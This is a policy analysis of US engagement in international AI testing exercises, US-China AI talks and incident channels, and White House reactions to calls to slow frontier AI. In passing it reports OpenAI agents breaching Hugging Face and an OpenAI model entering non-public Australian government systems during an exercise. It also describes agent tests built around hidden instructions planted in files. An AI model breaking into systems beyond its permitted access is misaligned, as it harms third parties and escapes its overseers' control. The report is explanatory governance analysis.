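The teams' results also differed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, because the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The U.S. team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its prompts, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 82.7 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the United Kingdom. The scores combine how much of the right answer the model gives with how little it adds.

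These differences would matter if a pacing agreement restricted any model that scored above 80 on such a test. The same model would be over the limit in Washington and under it in London and Singapore. A developer could also stay under the limit by prompting its model badly. Governments would therefore have to agree on the test, the score limit, and how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities.

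The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its second exercise, which focused on safety, at the Paris summit. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an attempt to make tests work better across languages. Members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, had a third AI model score the replies and asked native speakers to check the scores. The AI scorer disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent). In some cases, a model warned the user against a harmful act but still gave part of the instructions.

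The U.S. contribution was so small that accounts of the exercise differ on whether there was one. Adan and colleagues found only U.S. input on the cybersecurity analysis and rated their evidence for it as low. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every other founding member as a participant, but not the United States. Trump was probably not responsible, or not solely responsible, for the limited U.S. role, since the exercise was published three weeks after he took office and must have been largely under way before then.

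The Americans had left by July 2025. The third exercise was the most relevant to what happened a year later at OpenAI, because it tested agents. Its report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026), covers 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the members translated from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as reading a file with a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, or posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so their mistakes could not hurt anyone.

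To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful requests and either complete the harmless ones safely or ask for clarification. Two other AI models judged the results, and people checked them. Adan and colleagues report that the models disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on which model was judging. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An agent takes many steps, and a judge has to work out from the record whether it did all of the harm, did part of it or failed to understand the task. These error rates are too high for anyone to rely on an automated judge alone to decide whether a developer has broken an agreement.

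Seah and colleagues wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank the two they tested, which they leave unnamed. The pilot had a similar purpose. The joint exercises have improved the science of testing, but the network designed none of them to decide whether a frontier model was safe to release.

Adan and colleagues also asked who controlled the tests. In each exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but the records show that Singapore ran them, and they record no Kenyan access to the models. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may understate what the smaller participants did. Even so, a country that cannot run a test itself has to trust the countries that can, and under a pacing agreement it would have to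 trust them on whether their own companies were keeping to the limit.

#### The change of name and the U.S. role today

The U.S. institute hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. They dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives three aims for its participation: to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

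In San Diego, the members agreed on eight points, including that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, report uncertainty and make their tests repeatable. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) also lists questions the members could not settle, including how much detail to publish about a dangerous capability and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. Both questions would come up again under any agreement to limit capabilities.

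In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. The guide shows that Washington still has influence there. It builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a U.S. draft on automated tests, and borrows its principles for designing them. But the guide is narrow. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers tests in which a computer grades the answers and leaves out most of what the Hugging Face incident made urgent:

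- tests of agents on long tasks;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- attempts to break through a model's safeguards;
- the interpretation of results.

The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper to accompany the guide, on questions left open in San Diego, but the U.S. institute did not. It also did not join the follow-up to the third exercise, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), in which only Singapore and South Korea took part. They tested how agents handle sensitive information in 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The United States remains a member and contributes technical drafts, but other countries are doing the published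 joint work on agents.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The U.S. institute has had three names in three years. In 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to work together on research and testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls these the first such agreements between the government and the industry. The institute also led a task force of defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies on the national security risks of AI.

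On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, gave the institute new duties and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the new centre as pro-innovation and pro-science. CAISI kept the job of evaluating models, but its international task changed more. The department instructed it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure U.S. dominance of international AI standards. CAISI can help write a common test under these orders, but it would need different orders to help build a common limit on American companies, unless the White House decided that the limit was neither burdensome nor foreign.

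CAISI's access to models then grew while its standing in Washington became less certain. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release. In June, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary early access to frontier models, but it gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to NIST. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear whether this early access would feed into CAISI's tests or run alongside them.

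A House committee advanced a bill on 25 June that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a commerce secretary can rename the centre or change its duties by announcement, as Lutnick did.

The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn, after Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" (SI). Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial SI systems.

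The White House was by then taking closer control of CAISSI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems. Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, would therefore share control of the U.S. member of the testing network.

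In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gave a fuller account. Two former officials told its reporter that the White House arrangement was informal. The head of NIST was running the centre temporarily, because one director had lost the job within days of starting in April and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

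Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both groups could be right, but for an international effort the loss of published results would be the greater problem. Whether or not the centre is powerful in Washington, other governments need to be able to read its findings and repeat its tests. The network's members, including the United States, agreed in San Diego that evaluators should make both possible.

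### The G7 and the Council of Europe

The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, began its Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023. By October, the seven governments had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The code asks companies to test their models for serious risks before and after release, report what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect the models from theft. Since 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

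The Hiroshima process still exists, but the G7 leaders have lost interest in it. Officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, yet Tanner and colleagues point out that the declarations from the G7 summit at Évian the following month do not mention it. The leaders discussed sharing information about incidents and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their AI commitments focused on protecting children. The process's most useful contribution to pacing is a common reporting form that companies from several countries already fill in, although nobody checks their answers.

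The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, an observer there, helped negotiate the treaty and signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The United States has not ratified the treaty and so is not bound by its terms.

Ratifying the treaty would do little to pace AI, because it regulates how people use AI and does not limit how powerful models can be. Governments that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to complain. They can exempt activities that protect national security and can choose how to deal with private companies, a choice that U.S. negotiators had wanted.

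### Military AI

The United States wrote its own political declaration on military AI and later declined to sign agreements written by others. It presented the declaration in February 2023 at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, and more than 50 countries have endorsed the revised version of November 2023. Those countries promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems thoroughly and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. An early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text omits this.

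At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that restored the point about nuclear weapons. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did. U.S. votes at the United Nations shifted similarly, from supporting General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 to opposing the next one in late 2025.

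In June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Tanner and colleagues. The new memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

### The United Nations

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI without a vote. The United States drafted the resolution, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to share its benefits with poorer countries. It does not cover military uses. The resolution is a recommendation and is not legally binding.

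Eighteen months later, the United States was arguing that the UN should stay out of AI governance. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The U.S. delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

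The panel's first report gives this objection little support. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Much of the report covers facts that any pacing effort would need. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, and warns that clear evidence of a danger may come too late to act on.

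The United States attended the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, but not at a high level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Governments that submitted views beforehand ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Even with a much more supportive U.S. delegation, it would have been hard to negotiate limits on a handful of companies at a two-day meeting of 193 countries.

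The United States has put more work into coalitions of its own. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. The group had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. China has been building a rival World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Pax Silica is non-binding and does not deal with safety, but its members control many of the materials that frontier AI depends on, so it would be a natural place to discuss chip supply if the administration ever wanted to pace development.

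In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work. The treaty banning these weapons has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors, in part because the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme in 2001. As of early December 2026, the treaty still had no agreed means of verification, with or without AI.

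The proposal is still a useful precedent because it shows that this administration does not object in principle to checking whether other countries obey a ban on a dangerous technology, including through a treaty. The administration seems to object most strongly to global governance where the rules would apply to American AI companies.

### What the record offers a pacing effort

Sorted by what each kind of cooperation can do, the U.S. record looks like this:

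| | U.S. contribution | Position in late 2026 | Use for pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Supported the first *International AI Safety Report* | Declined to back the second; voted against the UN panel | A common account of the risks |
| Shared testing | Founded the institute network and co-led its first exercise | A member, but absent from joint tests of agents | Methods for measuring capabilities |
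| Political declarations | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi; drafted texts on military AI and for the UN | Signs when the text is voluntary and favours growth | Shared aims that nobody enforces |
| Binding limits | Signed the Council of Europe treaty | Not ratified | None, since the treaty does not limit development |

The change of president explains the positions in the table's second column better than it explains the empty last row. The Biden administration was far more willing to discuss catastrophic risk, but it also never proposed an international limit on frontier development. Its most relevant achievement was the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Under that promise, each company set its own risk threshold and judged whether it had crossed it.

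If the United States decides to answer the July request, shared testing is the best place to start. Returning to the joint exercises would need no treaty or new law and would not slow any company down. The network would also gain access to the government that has testing agreements with five of the leading American developers. CAISI would have to publish its results again, and it would probably need more than its $10 million a year to do the work well.

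## What the United States and China have agreed on AI risk

China does not belong to the network of testing institutes, so the United States deals with it on AI risk mainly through direct talks. In November 2024, the two governments agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Nothing they have agreed to so far limits the pace of AI development in either country, and the published texts do not commit them to discussing a limit.

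### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

Analysts at Fudan University trace the U.S.-China dialogue on AI to a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, where Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the U.S. delegation, and a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation.

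The meeting produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue* quotes the Americans describing the talks as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese describing them as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two accounts otherwise had less in common. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to U.S. restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

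No second round of talks followed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this partly to the make-up of the delegations and advises both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts. Experts would have helped, but they could not have settled the dispute over U.S. restrictions.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their written accounts. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, it grew out of the Geneva talks, so those talks achieved more than had been apparent. The commitment was a bigger step for China than for the United States, which had already made it with Britain and France in 2022. Two months before the Lima meeting, China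 had stayed out of the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a similar clause.

Neither government defined "control". If an AI system recommended a launch and gave a president two minutes to approve it, a person would still make the decision, and both governments could call that compliance. The understanding also covers only one use of AI, regardless of how capable the model is, so it does not limit how fast models improve.

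### The dialogue and the channel

The governments held no further AI dialogue for two years. Trump revived the idea when he visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on AI talks between the two governments. Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury secretary, spoke more ambitiously of talks on "AI protocols" and counted them among the visit's three most important achievements.

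The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with Jamieson Greer, the U.S. trade representative, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

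Neither country has an obvious alternative to trade officials for discussing AI risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a body that combines the ability to test models with authority over security, industry and diplomacy. Bessent already negotiates with He, and Trump's June order on early access to frontier models had given the Treasury a leading role. But the U.S. government's model testers work at CAISSI, and the Chinese accounts of the New York session mention no technical experts.

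Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results afterwards. The American list is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

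| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

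The differences are small. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, so they apparently count the New York session as the first. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, the two terms should cover the same systems. They would differ only if someone used "super intelligence" in its older sense, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because hardly any present system could then cause a reportable incident.

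Neither text contains a threshold, a test, or a promise to hold anything back. The governments agreed only to establish the channel, and on 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something they had agreed to establish.

### Trump's reluctance and his officials' case for talking

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. During the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve U.S. leadership. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

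On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused such calls "despite Xi summit progress". Days earlier, a Chinese spokesperson had said China was willing to keep up exchanges through the inter-governmental dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

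Trump's officials defended the dialogue but set limits on it. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that the United States was committed to diplomacy on superintelligence but that talks must not "drift toward global governance". Stan also quotes him rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".

Bessent argued for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.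 China had not publicly listed either topic as part of the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Much of this is compatible with a president who refuses limits, because neither Bessent nor Kratsios asked for any. Sending an alert or explaining a test does not slow a company down. Exchanging testing methods is safety work, however, so it is harder to reconcile with Trump's reported refusal to work with China on safety.

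That exchange is also the part of Bessent's agenda closest to the tools that the July signatories requested. It would have to start with the basics, because even the three friendly governments in the testing network's first exercise initially got different scores. American and Chinese testers have published no such comparison, and they would have more reason to distrust each other's results.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain at this technical level. They propose a modest exchange on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, with no formal negotiation and no discussion of export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. Such a narrow dialogue would be more likely to survive a trade dispute, but it could help only with the tools for pacing, and governments would have to negotiate an actual limit elsewhere.

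### The Shenzhen meeting

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the U.S. Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI differ.

Trump said that the United States and China had agreed on guardrails for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the phrase as "minimum guardrails", while Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports it as "joint guardrails" and notes that Trump gave no details. He could have meant a limit on models, a rule about weapons, or just the alert line agreed in September.

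On the same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. This is consistent with his remark about guardrails, because two countries can make a rule for themselves without accepting a global one. But it makes a limit on American developers the least likely meaning of "guardrails."

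Bessent described a different agreement. On 20 November, he told the television network CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The second description is much narrower. If an officer orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation, but humans have not taken part in every decision.

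In the same interview, Bessent called the U.S. lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He said competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, because a rule about who launches an attack leaves both countries free to build the strongest models they can.

No joint text supports either man's account. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Thorbecke, China's account contains only the general aim of keeping AI "always under human control", the phrase Xi had used in Washington. The 2024 nuclear understanding is much narrower than the agreement Bessent described, but firmer, because both governments put it in writing.

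It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November. By 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for it, and they appear not to have announced a session or named participants since. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count Trump and Xi's conversation there as the promised exchange. Nothing public shows that anyone compared testing methods. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

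### What an incident channel has to settle

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed to build. To work, it needs rules on what counts as an incident, who reports it, to whom and how quickly, and what the recipient does in response. The difficulties become clear if one imagines that the July attack on Hugging Face had instead hit a Chinese company.

The governments would first have to decide whether such an attack qualifies. Experts at Tsinghua University suggest organising the dialogue around three kinds of risk taken from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society. The Hugging Face attack would be a malfunction. But these categories don't indicate how serious an incident is, so the channel would also need a severity threshold. If it is too low, minor faults will obscure the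 important warnings. The American proposal of September covered only threats to national security, so it might exclude an attack in which a private company lost limited data.

A smaller intrusion could still be dangerous if the victim misunderstood it. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company's systems and could not easily have told whether it was an accident or espionage. A sensible threshold would therefore cover any AI system that enters the other government's networks without permission, even if it does no damage.

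Companies will usually learn of an incident before governments do, but OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had breached another firm. Until then, OpenAI could not have given the U.S. government a warning to pass on to Beijing. Each country would need a way to make its developers report incidents quickly, and an office to receive the reports. The victim may also notice first, as Hugging Face did, so its government should be able to use the channel to ask whether the other country's systems are responsible.

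Fast warnings matter more for accidents involving AI agents than for most other accidents. If officials took 24 hours to approve a warning, agents working at the rate of OpenAI's in July would exchange roughly 12,000 more messages and files before it arrived. A short first notice, followed by details, would be better than a complete report that comes too late.

The message also has to reach someone who can understand it and act on it at any hour. A trade negotiator could pass it on but might not be able tohándle the technical question of whether a model had escaped from a test, while a technical office might lack the authority to tell the armed forces that an apparent attack was an accident. China's list of September results includes a plan for a separate military memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The two lines would need to be connected, because otherwise officials could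 receive different accounts of the same event.

Finally, the country receiving the warning needs to know how to respond. It could acknowledge the warning, check its own networks, preserve evidence and hold off on retaliating while the other side stops the system. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

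To send an honest warning that explains how a model escaped, a government might also have to reveal a software flaw that the other side could exploit, or a capability that a company had kept secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even this.

### The Cold War precedents

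Some people have likened the channel to a Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The hotline between Washington and Moscow was in fact a teleprinter link. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971, they added an agreement on nuclear accidents that explicitly required them to warn each other.

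| | 1963 hotline | 1971 nuclear accidents agreement | AI incident channel, as far as public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for a message | Any emergency a leader chooses to write about | Mainly a possible accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on missile warning systems; interference with those systems | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Who reports | The head of government | Either government | Either government; no office named |
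| How fast | Over a link kept running at all times | Immediately | Promptly; no deadline |
| To whom | The other head of government | The other government, over the hotline if urgent | Not public |
| What happens next | Staff deliver the message promptly to their leader | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless; both sides avoid actions the other could misread | Not public |

The hotline is a partial answer to LaRoche's criticism. Leaders used it in crises, starting with the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, even though it had no list of qualifying incidents. An AI channel could also be useful before anyone defines an incident, provided that both ends have staff and a reliable route to the leaders. Neither government has publicly confirmed that it has such staff or such a route.

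The 1971 agreement is the better model for the rest, but the American and Soviet governments could promise to report what happened to their weapons and warning systems because they owned them. An AI channel would lack this advantage because most frontier models belong to companies. The U.S. government could warn China only about incidents it knew of at OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors.

Neither the hotline nor the accidents agreement limited the number of nuclear weapons. The accidents agreement came out of arms control talks that began in 1969. Those talks led to the first caps on long-range missiles in 1972, almost nine years after the hotline was set up. The United States and China have announced no comparable talks on AI.

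## How the White House and outside critics answered the requests

The White House does not appear to have replied publicly to the July statement. President Trump came closest the day after its publication, when a reporter asked him about controls on AI following OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. "We're looking at controls," he answered (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). He added that China had "virtually no controls" and that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that the United States came second.

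Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with the White House about building the tools for pacing AI development, so that the government could slow it later if needed. No official seems to have said publicly whether the administration would help.

Instead, the administration finished a framework that week for voluntary government reviews of new AI models. Trump's executive order of 2 June lets the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their launch. The administration announced on 3 August that the framework was finished but did not disclose what was in it or when companies would start using it, Fortune (2026) reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had sent in edits to a draft in late July, reportedly attended a closed-door meeting on 4 August.

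The July signatories had presented their request as building on this kind of release monitoring. The administration went ahead with the monitoring but did not act on the rest of the request. A 30-day review can delay a release but does not slow work on the next model.

The silence was probably deliberate. David Sacks, who was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had been arguing against new controls for months. In June he said the United States led China by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

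In mid-July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of one kind of coding. Sacks used the release to attack "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The July statement came out eleven days later.

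### Trump, Sacks and Kratsios on slowing down

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September called for a slowdown. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him conceding that "we can put guardrails" but complaining of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

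*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) and *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (PBS News, 2026) treated this as a refusal. On the flight home, Trump said he would not downplay the concerns but expected "more good than bad" from AI. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026).

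Trump justified his rejection by predicting that the feared harms will not happen and by saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". His view of the race is close to the signatories' own premise. If the winner takes everything, a country that slows down alone risks losing, which is why they asked for an international effort. The race is therefore no reason to refuse a limit that also binds China, and his rejection rests on his prediction, for which he gave no evidence. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company. The break-in was far less serious than human extinction, but it was the kind of loss of control that the signatories were worried about.

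Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also wanted them to stop asking for favours in return. He accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability law, which lets people sue companies over harmful products. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

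Product liability is the most substantial part of Sacks's reply, because it could make racing less profitable for every American company without any agreement between them. If rushing a model out carries a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, a company that expects to pay for the damage faces an average cost of $1 billion, whatever its rivals do. That gives it a reason to take more care.

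But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the deterrent is weakest for the disasters that worry the signatories most. Product liability also generally covers products that companies sell, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. Constantin points out that the European Union has taken a similar approach. From 9 December, it will apply strict liability to standalone software, so victims will not have to prove negligence. However, this will supplement the EU's AI Act rather than replace it.

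Sacks recommended an agreement between competitors but opposed the antitrust waiver that Amodei thought it would need. Altman took a position between the two. ABC News reported that he wanted consistent federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Fox News on 20 September that a company that really believes its technology is unsafe should just stop, and does not need anyone to force it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026) ("The White House asks AI companies in return"), relaying a report by Business Insider, adds that he thought the government already had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. He also said talks with China on avoiding shared risks were essential.

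Kratsios in effect argued that the companies cannot be very frightened if they keep building. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely fear the race and keep building because it thinks dropping out would only make things worse. If the leading company stops, the world gains only as much time as the runner-up needs to catch up.

The advice also conflicts with the administration's main goal. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders had all backed a slowdown, build most of the frontier models the United States is relying on in its race with China. If these companies had stopped and the other American developers had not filled the gap, China would have caught up in six to nine months by Sacks's own estimate, an outcome Trump had said in July that he wanted to avoid.

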